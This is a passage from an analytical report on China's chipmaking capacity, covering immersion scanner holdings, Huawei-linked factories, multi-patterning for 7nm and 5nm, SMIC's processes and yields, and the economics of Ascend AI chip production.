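| YMTC | Flash memory | 2022 |
| SwaySure | DRAM | 2024 |
| Shenzhen Pengxinxu (PST, also called Pensun) | Chip manufacturing | 2024 |
| SiEn | Chip manufacturing | 2024 |

The ranking covers all the equipment and services these companies bought, so a company can rank high without owning many immersion scanners. It does show that memory and logic makers compete for the same suppliers' machines.

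CXMT is probably one of the largest holders. Tom's Hardware's *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV* (2026) puts CXMT's capacity at about 350,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026 and notes that it relies on immersion scanners and repeated exposure, without EUV. At that capacity, CXMT would process 4.2 million wafers a year. With each scanner at its theoretical ceiling of 2.4 million passes per year, it would need 1.75 scanners for each immersion pass a wafer requires. DRAM makers don't publish the number of passes, but ten would require at least 18 scanners and twenty at least 35. No factory runs at the ceiling, and at half that speed CXMT would need 35 to 70 scanners, or 10–20% of the whole fleet.

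YMTC probably needs fewer scanners per wafer. Flash memory makers increase storage mainly by stacking more layers of memory cells, so they depend less on printing finer lines. The House committee accordingly measures progress in flash memory by the number of layers and in logic chips by feature size.

Brown told ChinaTalk that the 1980i is good enough to make the kinds of HBM that Huawei's AI chips use: HBM2E, an older generation, and possibly some of its successor, HBM3. If CXMT gave up scanners so that SMIC could print more processors, Huawei might therefore run short of memory.

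For logic chips, purchase dates are more informative than customer lists. If ASML followed the US rule of October 2023, none of the 179 scanners that arrived in 2024 and 2025 went directly to SN1 and SN2, SMIC's 7nm factories. They could have received only machines from the remaining 164, which consist of the 28 advanced scanners, about 45 older ones and at most 91 of the 1980i family. SN1 and SN2 had to share these with every memory maker and older-chip factory in China.

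At least on paper, the later 1980i scanners went to factories that make older chips or that no government had yet listed as advanced. SMIC has several factories for older chips, as does Hua Hong, another large Chinese foundry. Hua Hong, SMIC and CXMT are due to receive some of the first Chinese-built immersion scanners. Demand for older chips is real, and the House committee found that China's share of the world market for them was growing while its share of advanced logic remained small.

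### Huawei's network of factories

SwaySure, PST and SiEn are particularly important because of their links to Huawei. In October 2024 the House committee's chairman and senior Democrat wrote to the Commerce Department that all three appeared to be part of Huawei's "clandestine chip network". The department added them to the Entity List that December. By then they had bought enough from all five equipment makers to rank among the suppliers' top 30 Chinese customers for 2022 to 2024.

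An investment company belonging to the Shenzhen city government's state-assets agency owns SwaySure, PST and Pengxinwei (PXW), which the committee describes as a major Huawei factory. The same company also owns SiCarrier, an equipment maker whose subsidiary Yuliangsheng is developing a Chinese immersion scanner. The committee says Huawei had also held serious talks about investing directly in SiEn. It reports that factories in this network have used American, Dutch and Japanese equipment to build Huawei's chips, but does not say whether those were 7nm chips.

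Licensing scanners by buyer is difficult because a government can list a company only after it learns what the company does. PXW went on the Entity List in December 2022, but SiEn and PST, which had similar connections, stayed off it for two more years. The committee noted that Lam Research, an American maker of etching equipment, may have replaced some of its sales to listed companies between 2023 and 2024 with sales to newer companies that Washington had not yet listed. Lam does not make lithography machines, but an ASML customer could have taken advantage of the same delay. Even after Washington listed SiEn and PST, the Dutch government could still license 1980i scanners for them.

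SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (2025) reports that Huawei is building its own factories, that export controls cover only some of them, and that Huawei is working with SMIC on process technology. Scanners alone aren't enough to make 7nm chips, and SMIC's engineers spent years learning how to combine exposures, etching and deposition so that enough chips work. If Huawei's factories can draw on that knowledge, they could use a legally purchased 1980i for advanced production much sooner than a company starting from nothing.

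The committee regards all this as one coordinated national effort, and notes that state-owned enterprises accounted for 69% of the five equipment makers' Chinese revenue in 2024. State ownership makes it easier for Beijing to ask one company to help another, but the companies may not do so willingly or efficiently, since SMIC and the Huawei-linked factories also compete for engineers, customers and subsidies. The committee said it did not investigate possible violations of export law, and it did not accuse any equipment maker of one.

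### How scanners for older chips can end up making advanced ones

Brown and Khan warn that Chinese firms could use a scanner from an older-generation factory for advanced chips in several ways. The simplest is to upgrade the production line around it. A 28nm line already has immersion scanners, so its owner could start making 7nm chips there by adding more precise etching, deposition and measuring equipment, without moving the scanners or changing the factory's name or address. But 7nm wafers need more passes through the scanners, so the company would have to give up much of its older business.

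A company could also move a scanner, or important components of one, to a restricted factory. The move could damage the delicate machine, and the new site has to align and test it again before production starts. A company that has stockpiled more scanners than it needs can move the spares without losing production, but one whose scanners are all in use has to make fewer of its other chips.

Factories can also share the work by sending half-finished wafers to each other. A restricted factory could print the transistors and the finest wires, then send the wafers to an unrestricted factory to finish the wiring. The restricted factory's best scanners would then spend all their time on the layers that only they can print well. Alternatively, the unrestricted factory could use its 1980i scanners for some of the fine layers, but that would be harder because one factory's scanners would have to line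 up their patterns with those printed at the other.

If two factories shared production, a licensing authority would find it difficult to detect. Every scanner would stay at its licensed location, and the second factory could truthfully say that it had not made a complete 7nm chip. Moving wafers between factories adds cost, delay and some risk of contamination, but chipmakers already send finished wafers to separate packaging plants.

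Brown and Khan present these methods as risks. Apart from the CXMT example, the evidence is mostly of motive, opportunity and ties between companies. It is enough to doubt that a scanner sold for making 28nm chips will always be used for them, but it does not show how many scanners have already changed use.

How many scanners China could reassign to advanced chips depends on which factories the government and the companies would be willing to sacrifice. Carmakers, appliance makers and telecoms companies in China all need older chips, and a shortage would hurt them. Taking scanners from CXMT would reduce memory production when HBM is scarce. The easiest machines to reassign are therefore uninstalled or underused scanners at companies that also make advanced chips or work closely with one that does. Outsiders do not know how many such machines there are. The House committee recommended that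 the US require location tracking on exported chipmaking equipment, which would help officials notice a scanner that had moved, but not an upgraded production line or a shipment of half-finished wafers.

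## How repeated exposure reaches 7nm

A scanner that prints 28nm chips can also print 7nm chips with the same lens and light if the factory changes what it does to the wafer between exposures. An NXT:1980i can print lines at a pitch of about 76 nm in one exposure, twice its rated half-pitch of 38 nm. The finest wires in TSMC's 7nm process have a pitch of 40 nm, and the fins, the thin silicon ridges that form its transistors, are about 30 nm apart. The factory therefore has to fit two or three lines into the space where one exposure can print one.

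A chip factory can expose a layer several times, adding some of the lines each time, or expose it once and use the edges of the printed lines as a template for more. Engineers call both methods multi-patterning, and a 7nm factory uses both, often on the same layer.

### Splitting the pattern between exposures

The more direct method is litho-etch-litho-etch (LELE). To make wires at a 40 nm pitch, the factory goes through these steps:

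1. It covers the layer with a hard mask, a thin, tough film that will hold the pattern.
2. It adds photoresist, exposes every second wire at a pitch of 80 nm, and etches those lines into the hard mask.
3. It strips off the resist, coats the wafer again and exposes the remaining wires through a second mask, halfway between the first ones.
4. It etches the combined pattern into the layer underneath.

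The lines must also be thinner than the scanner normally prints them. At an 80 nm pitch, lines and gaps come out about 40 nm wide, so the factory adjusts the exposure and etching to shrink each line to about 20 nm.

In theory, two exposures reduce the pitch from 76 nm to 38 nm, three to 25 nm, and four to 19 nm. Real processes fall well short of this because wiring contains corners and line ends, which print less cleanly than long parallel lines. Samsung used four exposures to make wires at a 44 nm pitch in its 8nm process. LELE can produce almost any shape, but each exposure can be slightly misaligned with the others.

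### Growing extra lines from the edges of the first

Self-aligned double patterning (SADP) avoids that weakness by making all the lines from one exposure. For the same 40 nm pitch, the factory prints temporary lines called mandrels at a pitch of 80 nm and trims them to 20 nm wide. It then deposits a film 20 nm thick over the whole wafer and etches straight down, which removes the film from the tops of the mandrels and the surface between them but leaves it on the mandrels' sides. When the factory dissolves the mandrels, each one leaves two thin walls, called spacers, so there are twice as many lines as the scanner printed, at a pitch of 40 nm.

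The spacers' width depends on the thickness of the film, which deposition machines control very precisely, and creating the spacers doesn't require aligning a later exposure with an earlier one. But errors in the mandrels carry over. If the mandrels are 22 nm wide instead of 20, the gaps between the spacers alternate between 22 and 18 nm, a defect called pitch walking.

Self-aligned quadruple patterning (SAQP) repeats the process, using the spacers from the first round as the mandrels for the second. It cuts a 76 nm pitch to 19 nm. TSMC uses it for the fins of its 7nm transistors. To get fins 30 nm apart, a factory needs to print mandrels only every 120 nm, which an immersion scanner can do easily.

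Imec, a Belgian chip research institute, describes SAQP as a single lithography step followed by extra deposition and etching. SemiAnalysis describes it as four layers of lithography that must line up with one another, which suggests four passes through the scanner. The difference matters for estimating China's capacity. By imec's description, quadrupling the number of lines doesn't by itself use more scanner time. It uses more time on deposition and etching machines, in which American companies lead and which the US has restricted since 2022.

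### Why the lines need cutting

Spacers can only make long parallel lines, and because each spacer runs all the way round its mandrel, the lines join up at the ends. A circuit needs separate segments of different lengths. The factory therefore exposes the layer again with a cut mask, which marks the places where it will remove a piece of line. (When the spacers become the gaps between wires, the factory uses a similar "block" mask.)

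These extra exposures bring back the alignment problem. A cut has to cover the full width of one line without touching the line on either side. Suppose the lines and gaps are equally wide. At a 40 nm pitch, the target line's edge is 10 nm from its centre, and the nearest edge of the next line is 30 nm from that same centre. Placing the edge of the cut halfway between them, at 20 nm, leaves 10 nm of room for error in each direction. This margin is a quarter of the pitch, so it falls to 7.5 nm for fins at a 30 nm pitch and 7 nm for wires at 28 nm.

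Misalignment is only one of the errors that use up this margin. Cuts also vary in size, their corners print round, and the edges of the lines are rough. A cut that lands too far to one side leaves a thread of unwanted metal or removes part of the next wire.

If cuts are too close together to print in one exposure, the factory needs a second or third cut mask. TSMC's design rules for 7nm keep the cuts far enough apart to need only one, so a layer of its finest wires can be printed in two passes. Other companies' demonstrations at a 40 nm pitch used three masks in total. Vias, the small holes that connect wiring layers vertically, can also require extra exposures. Spacers are little help with holes, so the factory has to split densely packed vias between exposures.

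### What 7nm and 5nm need

Fins, gates (the electrodes that switch transistors on and off) and the finest metal wires all have pitches below 76 nm, so they need multi-patterning on an immersion scanner.

| Feature | 7nm-class pitch | Method with immersion | 5nm-class pitch | Method with immersion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fins | about 30 nm | Quadrupling | under 30 nm | Quadrupling |
| Gates | 54–60 nm | Doubling | about 51 nm | Doubling |
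| Finest metal | 40 nm | Doubling | 28 nm | Quadrupling |

The two generations differ mainly in the metal. TSMC's 40 nm metal pitch is just above the 38 nm that doubling can reach. Intel chose a 36 nm pitch for the process it called 10nm, which is about as dense as TSMC's 7nm. Doubling would have required mandrels at a 72 nm pitch, almost exactly the physical limit for immersion, so Intel used quadrupling for its finest wires. The process arrived years late, and Tom's Hardware's *China bets on DUV as EUV blockade reshapes chipmaking* cites it as proof of how costly and yield-sensitive DUV multi-patterning can be. Intel also made other changes at the same time, including to the metal in some of its wires, so multi-patterning was probably not the only cause of the delay.

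TSMC is the better precedent for SMIC. It introduced EUV only in a later version of its 7nm process. *China AI & Semiconductors Rise* (Patel, Ahmad and Xie, 2023) reports that TSMC used the original 1980i to raise output to more than 100,000 wafers a month at very high yield.

### Overlay is the hard limit

Resolution sets no firm limit on multi-patterning, because a factory can in principle always add another exposure or another round of spacers. Overlay, the alignment between exposures, makes each addition harder. If a factory aligns the second and third exposures of a layer to the first, each with an independent error of 2.5 nm, the typical error between the second and third is about 3.5 nm (2.5 × √2). The gaps also shrink with each generation. An error of 2.5 nm is an eighth of a 20 nm gap, but more than a sixth of the 14 nm gap in a 5nm process.

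How good overlay has to be depends on the chip's design and on how well the factory controls its other errors, so there is no official threshold for 7nm. Engineers' rough targets are tighter than the 1980Di's ratings, though not by much at 7nm:

| | Same machine | Between machines |
|---|---|---|
| Rough target for 7nm | 1.5 nm | 2.0 nm |
| Rough target for 5nm | 1.1 nm | 1.5 nm |
| NXT:1980Di rating | 1.6 nm | 2.5 nm |

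The chip industry's international roadmap sets a much looser overlay requirement of 3.6 nm for the 7nm generation. TSMC's production record is stronger evidence than either set of targets, and it shows that the 1980i's overlay is good enough for 7nm. Tom's Hardware likewise calls the 2.5 nm overlay between machines crucial for multi-patterning at that level. With that rating, most exposures can be done on whichever scanner is free, and a wafer has to return to the same machine only for the few layers that need 1.6 nm.

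The NXT:2000i and its successors have better overlay, though the 2000i's gain may be as little as 0.1 nm when a wafer stays on the same machine. Later models improve on that, and SemiAnalysis gives an overlay of 1.5 nm for the NXT:2100i. If that is the figure between machines, as seems likely, a factory with several 2100i scanners could meet the rough target for 5nm without keeping each wafer on one machine.

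Better overlay mainly means more working chips and simpler scheduling at 7nm, but it could decide whether a layer is practical at denser nodes. Chinese-owned factories have few scanners with this better overlay, so those scanners are most useful for the cuts and vias with the least room for error.

Owners can also improve the scanners they already have. They can measure more accurately where each pattern has landed and feed the results into the scanner's software, which corrects some of the error on the next wafer. According to Fedasiuk and Torres, the December 2024 US rule restricted licences for software that could reconfigure DUV scanners for multi-patterning, but Chinese engineers have reportedly kept developing their own tools for making 7nm chips on ASML's older machines.

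### How many passes a 7nm wafer needs

Published counts of 7nm lithography steps range from about 40 to more than 80, largely because the higher figures include every exposure on every kind of scanner. Before 7nm production began, Gartner analyst Samuel Wang said in Semiconductor Engineering's *7nm Fab Challenges* that a 7nm logic wafer could need more than 80 passes without EUV, compared with 50 at 28nm.

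Many of those passes don't need an immersion scanner. Patel and colleagues estimate that SMIC's 7nm process has over 60 lithography layers, about 40 of them critical. They cautiously assumed that all 60 would need a 1980i, but suggested that SMIC might reduce that to 50. They count each pass through the scanner as a layer, so their figures imply 40 to 60 immersion passes per wafer. If "layer" instead meant a finished layer, which can take several exposures, the number would be higher, up to the roughly 80 passes that the whole wafer needs.

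Another estimate starts from the critical layers. Fedasiuk and Torres say that about a dozen layers need two to four exposures each on an immersion scanner, or 24–48 passes in total. Some less demanding layers also need one immersion exposure each. This is consistent with 40 to 60 passes, and that range is reasonable for estimating capacity as long as the result carries the same uncertainty of about 20% either way.

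EUV reduces the number of immersion passes but does not eliminate them. Fedasiuk and Torres estimate that Chinese factories use 1.5 to 2 times as many immersion scanner hours per wafer as TSMC does with EUV. They don't show how they calculated this, but a rough check is possible. TSMC's later 7nm-class processes moved four or five layers to EUV. If one EUV exposure replaces three or four immersion passes, TSMC saves 12 to 20 passes per wafer. Subtracting those from the 40 to 60 passes needed without EUV leaves 20 to 48, so the process without EUV needs 1.25 to 2 times as many.

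| 7nm-class process | Immersion passes per wafer | EUV passes per wafer |
|---|---|---|
| Immersion only | about 40–60 | 0 |
| With EUV on four or five layers | about 20–48 | 4–5 |

The penalty is therefore noticeable but not prohibitive at 7nm, which helps explain why TSMC was willing to start 7nm production without EUV. It grows at 5nm because more layers need quadruple patterning, with several cuts each, while a factory with EUV can print most of those layers in one exposure.

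### What SMIC has made

SMIC has published very little about its advanced processes, so the best evidence comes from companies that buy finished products and take the chips apart. In July 2022, the Canadian firm TechInsights reported finding a 7nm SMIC chip in a Bitcoin-mining machine. A mining chip is an easy first product because it is small, repeats the same simple circuit many times and contains little memory, which is among the densest and hardest parts of a processor to print. The discovery showed that SMIC could make 7nm features, but not that it could make a complex processor. Analysts generally attribute the chip to N+1, the predecessor of N+2.

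The complex processor, the Kirin 9000S, appeared in Huawei's Mate 60 Pro phone in 2023. It combined general-purpose processor cores, graphics and a modem, all made on N+2. Patel and colleagues judged N+2 to be a true 7nm process in density, although its individual pitches differ from TSMC's. TechInsights' images showed fairly clean transistors and lower wiring layers, which Patel and colleagues took as a sign of a healthy process. They also compared a small processor core in the Kirin with the same core in a 2022 Qualcomm chip, made on a newer Samsung process labeled 4nm. The two cores were about equal in performance and power consumption, partly because Samsung's process was, in their view, poor.

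Patel and colleagues attribute SMIC's progress partly to former TSMC engineers and partly to equipment. They say SMIC got effectively the same tools that TSMC and Intel used at 7nm by telling suppliers they were for 28nm production. They cite no documents for that accusation, but it fits what CSIS's industry sources said about SMIC's later purchases of American deposition tools.

In December 2025 TechInsights identified SMIC's denser N+3 process in the Kirin 9030, the processor in Huawei's Mate 80 phones. It described N+3 as an extension of SMIC's 7nm process that was still clearly less dense than the 5nm processes of TSMC and Samsung. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, puts N+3 at 113 million transistors per square millimetre and calls it SMIC's leading process in mass production. Huawei's Ascend 950 AI chips use N+3, while Nvidia's Rubin chips use TSMC's N3P process, which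 has about 224 million transistors per square millimetre, nearly twice as many.

| Process | Where it first appeared | Transistors per mm² |
|---|---|---|
| SMIC N+1 | Bitcoin-mining chip, identified in 2022 | – |
| SMIC N+2 | Huawei Kirin 9000S, 2023 | close to TSMC's 7nm |
| TSMC N7 | 2018 | about 91 million |
| SMIC N+3 | Huawei Kirin 9030, 2025 | 113 million |
| SMIC N+4 | Expected in Huawei's Ascend 970, late 2028 | 137 million |
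| TSMC N5 | 2020 | about 138 million |
| TSMC N3P | Nvidia Rubin, among others | about 224 million |

A teardown is good evidence of what a factory can print, because analysts can measure the pitches directly under an electron microscope. It is much weaker evidence of how the factory printed them, and it can't show how many chips the factory threw away. Analysts can infer that SMIC used immersion scanners because it has no EUV machines and because immersion scanners can produce all of the measured pitches with double or quadruple patterning.

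### Can the same scanners reach 5nm?

In purely optical terms, DUV tools can make 5nm-class wires. SemiAnalysis calculated in January 2023 that quadrupling would produce TSMC's 28 nm metal pitch at a k1 of 0.391. This requires mandrels every 112 nm, which are much easier to print than the mandrels every 80 nm used to make 7nm wires by doubling. Imec used quadrupling for its 5nm-class metal layer and printed the mandrels on an NXT:1970i, an older model than the 1980i.

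However, imec then used EUV for the block mask. SMIC's main technical difficulty is that it would have to split those blocks over several immersion exposures and place each one to within a few nanometres. Chipmakers can reduce the number of masks by designing circuits with fewer and more widely spaced cuts, or by making neighbouring lines from different materials so that a misplaced cut removes only the intended line. Both methods take years to develop, and restricting where cuts can go usually makes the circuit larger, which loses some of the density gained from finer lines.

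In 2023, Patel and colleagues were confident that SMIC would reach 5nm without EUV, and they expected a true 5nm chip from Huawei and SMIC in 2025 or 2026. They argued that the 1980i's overlay was good enough for a 5nm process with more than 130 million transistors per square millimetre at acceptable yields. They estimated that doing without EUV would raise lithography costs by 55–60% but total processing costs by only about 20%, before counting extra defective chips.

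Gilli and colleagues are more sceptical. They write that EUV machines currently have no alternative for chips at 5nm and below, and that multi-patterning becomes progressively less competitive for the most critical layers. Semiconductor Engineering had warned years earlier that differences between masks, alignment errors and the physical limits of immersion lithography would together cause serious problems at 7nm and 5nm. Fedasiuk and Torres are otherwise worried about how much China can produce, but they cite estimates that SMIC's 5nm process costs 40–50% more than TSMC's and that its yield may be as low as 20%.

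The disagreement is partly about what counts as success. TSMC would never choose a process that costs 40% more than its competitor's, but SMIC doesn't compete with TSMC for Huawei's orders, since US rules prevent TSMC from making Huawei's chips. Being uncompetitive is therefore a weaker objection to SMIC's process than to any other foundry's. The sceptics' technical case has held up better. N+3 reached production within the period that Patel and colleagues predicted, but at 113 million transistors per square millimetre instead of 130 million or more. It is about a quarter denser than TSMC's first 7nm process and nearly a fifth less dense than TSMC's first 5nm process.

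SMIC's next step, N+4, would close that gap. Epoch AI expects it to be about 20% denser than N+3 and thinks the Ascend 970 will probably use it in late 2028, about eight years after TSMC reached the same density. Epoch AI doesn't expect SMIC to move past a 5nm-equivalent process this decade. Quadrupling could in theory go further, since its 19 nm limit is below the roughly 24 nm of a 3nm process, but each step would add passes and leave less room for error in every cut.

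## Why yield is low and what it costs

Every exposure, etch and deposition step can add a fatal defect to a wafer, such as a particle that breaks a wire or a residue that joins two. Chipmakers without EUV need more of these steps. Tom's Hardware cites a published comparison in which SMIC's DUV-only 7nm process needs about 19 masks for spacer-based multi-patterning from the transistors up to the second metal layer, while TSMC's EUV-assisted version needs about 10.

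Poor alignment between exposures also kills dies. *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?* (Ahmad and Wagner, 2026) describes a teardown of Huawei's Kirin 9030 phone processor, which measured the finest wires of SMIC's N+3 process at a 32.5 nm pitch. That pitch requires quadruple patterning, and the wires' widths alternate between about 21.5 and 24 nm. TSMC's N6 process reaches nearly the same transistor density with a wire pitch of about 40 nm, which requires only double patterning. N+3 therefore needs more masks and is more sensitive to misalignment. Its fins are also taller and thinner than TSMC's, and Ahmad and Wagner warn that fins that are too tall and thin become fragile and reduce yield.

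CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, from early 2025, attributes SMIC's low yield partly to a shortage of machines that inspect and measure wafers between steps, which a factory needs to find defects and fix them. It also blames low production volume, since engineers learn from each batch. Its sources said that the American tools SMIC had recently acquired came from SiEn, PST and a Huawei factory in Dongguan. Shilov's *Huawei reportedly facing bad AI chip yields* adds that foreign suppliers' reluctance to service machines in China had led to more breakdowns and more defective chips.

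### The yield formula

Suppose fatal defects land on a wafer at random. The average number on one die is its area multiplied by the defect density, and the chance that a die has none is

yield = exp(−die area × defect density)

where exp(x) means e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. Doubling the area squares the yield, so a process that gets 50% on one die gets 25% on a die twice as large.

Huawei's Kirin 9020 phone processor, which SMIC makes on N+2, measures 136.6 mm², according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei sticks to 7nm for latest processor as China's chip advancements stall*. CSIS puts SMIC's yield on such chips at 50–70%. A 70% yield implies a density of −ln(0.70) / 1.37 cm², or about 0.26 defects per cm². At that density, a 665 mm² die, the size Huawei uses in its Ascend 910B and 910C, would have 1.73 fatal defects on average and a yield of 18%. This is close to the 20% yield that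 CSIS's sources report for that die. If phone chips yield 50%, the same formula gives only 3% for the AI die.

| Defects per cm² | Basis | 137 mm² phone die | 400 mm² (Ascend 950) | 665 mm² (Ascend 910C) | 800 mm² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.07 | TSMC's N5 and N6, estimated in 2023 | 91% | 76% | 63% | 57% |
| 0.14 | SMIC's N+2, estimated in 2023 | 83% | 57% | 39% | 33% |
| 0.26 | Phone chips at 70% | 70% | 35% | 18% | 12% |
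| 0.51 | Phone chips at 50% | 50% | 13% | 3% | 2% |

The formula also fits TSMC's early 7nm production. CSIS gives a defect-free yield of 41.5% for Nvidia's first 7nm AI chips in 2020, which had 826 mm² dies. This implies about 0.11 defects per cm². At that density, Apple's 83 mm² A12 phone chip would yield 92%, and CSIS says it yielded over 90%. SMIC's defect density in early 2025 was therefore probably more than twice TSMC's in 2020.

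Small differences in defect density affect yield much more for large dies. If each of the nine extra masks added just 0.01 defects per cm², a hypothetical but modest figure, SMIC would lose about 12% of the phone dies and 45% of the 910C dies that would otherwise be good.

### What the formula leaves out

Real defects cluster. A scratch or a dirty patch ruins several neighbouring dies and leaves the rest of the wafer cleaner than average, so more dies survive than the simple formula predicts. Engineers often use a modified version:

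yield = (1 + die area × defect density ÷ α)^(−α)

A smaller α means tighter clustering of defects. With α at 2, a phone-chip yield of 70% implies a yield of 26% for the 665 mm² die, instead of 18%. CSIS's figure of 20% lies between the two.

A die with a defect can still be usable, because AI processors contain many copies of the same computing core, and a manufacturer can switch off a faulty core and sell the chip as a lower grade. Suppose such cores take up half of the 665 mm² die and the defect density is 0.26 per cm². Then 18% of dies have no defects, 33% have at most one, and 40% have at most two, counting only dies whose defects all fall in the cores. Nvidia sells many of these lower-grade chips, but CSIS reports that customers have little interest in Huawei's.

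A die without defects can still run too slowly or use too much power. Patel and colleagues called the share of dies that meet speed and power limits the more important unknown for SMIC. A chipmaker with too few passing dies can relax the limits, but then phones of the same model perform differently. Users on Chinese forums reported little variation between phones with the Kirin 9000S, which Patel and colleagues took as a good sign for SMIC's pass rate, though not as proof.

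### Reported yields at SMIC

Published yield figures for SMIC come from anonymous sources or outside estimates. Tsai and Li, in *Huawei Ascend 910C reportedly hits 40% yield, turns profitable*, relayed a Financial Times report of February 2025 that the chip's yield had risen to nearly 40% and that Huawei was aiming for 60%. For the 5nm-class process, Wccftech reported one tipster's claim of 60–70% and another's view that the figure was invented.

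| Source | Date | Process and chip | Reported figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commentators whom Patel and colleagues reject | 2023 | N+2, chip not named | 10% | Probably dies |
| Patel and colleagues | September 2023 | N+2 | 0.14 defects per cm² | Defects on dies |
| CSIS | Early 2025 | N+2, phone processors | 50–70% | Dies |
| CSIS | Early 2025 | N+2, Ascend 910B | 20% | Dies with full performance |
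| CSIS | Early 2025 | Ascend 910C | 75% | Packages that survive assembly |
| Financial Times, via Tsai and Li | February 2025 | N+2, Ascend 910C | Nearly 40% | Unclear |
| Tipster, via Wccftech | About 2025 | 5nm-class, chip not named | 60–70% | Unclear |
| Fedasiuk and Torres | April 2026 | 5nm-class, chip not named | As low as 20% | Unclear |

Die size explains much of the spread, since a process that yields 70% on phone chips can easily yield 20% on larger AI chips. The two 5nm-class figures are therefore nearly useless unless we know which chip each one refers to.

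The disputed yield figures of 20% and 40% for Ascend chips refer to dies of the same size. CSIS's industry sources rejected the Financial Times figure of 40%, and CSIS suggested that the newspaper's sources had counted chips with degraded performance. That is plausible, because allowing up to two faulty cores in the example above raises the yield from 18% to 40%. The term "910C yield" is also ambiguous, because each 910C contains two dies, many of them made by TSMC. It could refer to SMIC's dies, to finished packages or to some mixture of the two.

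The 40% figure nearly matches the 39% yield implied by Patel and colleagues' defect density of 0.14. However, they published that density seventeen months earlier, based on what they called "soft remarks" from sources in China. If it was right in 2023, SMIC could already have made the 910C's dies at 39% yield then, and the Financial Times would have had no improvement to report. Tom's Hardware was still quoting 0.14 in August 2026, but the evidence for it was no stronger. Patel and colleagues also used a 50% yield to estimate how many Nvidia H100 dies SMIC could make, although their own density gives about 32% for a die of that size.

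CSIS's figures are the most useful because they specify the chip, define what counts as working, and are consistent with each other. They suggest roughly 0.25 defects per cm² for N+2 in early 2025. SMIC has probably improved since then, as CSIS expected it to with more tools and production, but SemiAnalysis still described its 7nm-class yields as poor in September 2025. Huawei's reported yield target of 60% would require about 0.08 defects per cm² on a 665 mm² die, close to TSMC's level, unless Huawei was counting degraded chips as working.

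There is no comparable figure for N+3. It is newer than N+2 and harder to make, so its defect density could well be higher. TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) concluded that N+3 works for a phone chip but would have low yields on much larger AI dies and is unsuitable for them.

### Why Huawei made its AI dies smaller

Huawei's Ascend 950 has two logic dies of about 400 mm² each, while the 910C has two of 665 mm². Epoch AI thinks Huawei probably made the dies smaller to improve yield, since it depends on SMIC much more for the 950 than it did for the 910C. The table shows how many chips the working dies from one wafer could make, before packaging losses. The last row is a hypothetical chip with all of the 950's silicon in one die.

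| Logic dies per chip | Dies that fit on a wafer | Chips per wafer at 0.26 defects per cm² | Chips per wafer at 0.14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two of 665 mm² (910C) | 80 | 7 | 16 |
| Two of 400 mm² (950) | 143 | 25 | 41 |
| One of 800 mm² | 65 | 8 | 21 |

Part of the 950's gain over the 910C comes from using 40% less silicon per chip. The comparison with the single 800 mm² die shows the effect of yield more clearly because the amount of silicon is the same. Splitting that die in two triples output at 0.26 defects per cm² and doubles it at 0.14, so the split helps SMIC more than it would help TSMC.

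The gain depends on testing the dies before assembly. If Huawei paired untested dies, both would work in only 12% of pairs (35% × 35%), the same yield as a single 800 mm² die. Testing lets it pair only working dies. But Huawei has to connect the two dies inside the package, and data moves more slowly between dies than within one.

The figures for the 950 use N+2's defect density, although SMIC makes the chip on N+3. If N+3 has twice as many defects per cm², a wafer provides only enough dies for about nine 950s. That would still be more than the number of 910Cs from an N+2 wafer with half the defect density.

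TechInsights' *The $100 Billion Question* (2026), published two months after the sceptical assessment of N+3, says that smaller dies with advanced packaging could give Chinese companies reasonable yields and large volumes. But N+4 will be only modestly denser than N+3, so most of the fourfold performance improvement that Huawei plans by the Ascend 970 has to come from larger dies or more dies per package, as Epoch AI points out. Larger dies lower yield again, and each additional die makes the package harder to assemble and a failed package more expensive.

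### Who pays for the failed dies

The cost of a working die is

cost per working die = wafer cost ÷ (dies per wafer × yield)

Patel and colleagues' estimate that a 5nm wafer costs about 20% more without EUV is based on lithography making up about 30% of the total cost. Fedasiuk and Torres's premium of 40–50% over TSMC is harder to trace, and Wccftech attributes a similar figure, 50%, to a tipster. The premium probably applies to the cost of a wafer. If it applied to the cost of a working chip, a 20% yield at SMIC would mean that TSMC's yield was at most 30%, which is far too low for its established 5nm process.

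Low yield adds more to SMIC's cost per working die than its higher wafer cost does. With 0.07 defects per cm², TSMC would get a yield of 76% on a 400 mm² die. If SMIC's yield is 35% and its wafers cost 45% more than TSMC's, each working die costs 1.45 × 76 ÷ 35, or about three times as much as TSMC's. At a 20% yield, it costs about five and a half times as much.

Foundries usually charge by the wafer, so Huawei bears most of the loss unless SMIC gives it a discount. Fedasiuk and Torres say both companies have been willing to absorb the cost. SMIC's accounts don't show much strain. Its gross margin rose from 20.1% in the first quarter of 2026 to 29.9% in the third, according to Tom's Hardware's *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* and The Standard's *SMIC Q3 net profit surges 123pc to US$428.4m*. Those margins cover all of SMIC's products, most of them older chips, so they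 could hide a loss on 7nm-class wafers. But SMIC has also been raising prices, and Chinese AI chip designers have no other domestic foundry that mass-produces 7nm-class chips.

Huawei can afford expensive dies because AI chips sell for so much. Epoch AI assumes a price of about $20,000 for the 950DT, a version of the Ascend 950. If a wafer provides dies for 25 chips and three-quarters of them survive packaging, as CSIS reports for the 910C, Huawei can sell about $380,000 worth of chips from one wafer. Memory and packaging take a large part of that, but even TSMC's most advanced wafers cost only tens of thousands of dollars. The Financial Times reported that Huawei's Ascend line first became profitable at a yield of nearly 40%.

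Patel and colleagues argued that subsidies would make even a 5nm-class process economical for SMIC. The government wants Chinese companies to source 70% of their silicon wafers domestically this year, Tom's Hardware reports, and Chinese designers can't turn to TSMC for their AI chips. Buyers of Chinese AI chips therefore pay part of the cost of low yields through higher prices, and taxpayers pay part through subsidies. According to American Affairs, SMIC has been under pressure to make Huawei's most advanced designs despite "low and inconsistent yields". If SMIC were choosing purely on profit, it might have used the wafers for something else.

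SMIC could instead use its advanced wafers to make phone chips. A wafer holds about 460 Kirin-sized dies, of which about 320 work at a 70% yield, but it provides dies for only seven 910Cs. Each 910C therefore takes the place of about 46 phone processors. A 950 would take the place of about 13, if N+3 has no more defects than N+2. SemiAnalysis said in September 2025 that SMIC gave Ascend dies a fairly small share of its advanced capacity because phone processors made better business sense.

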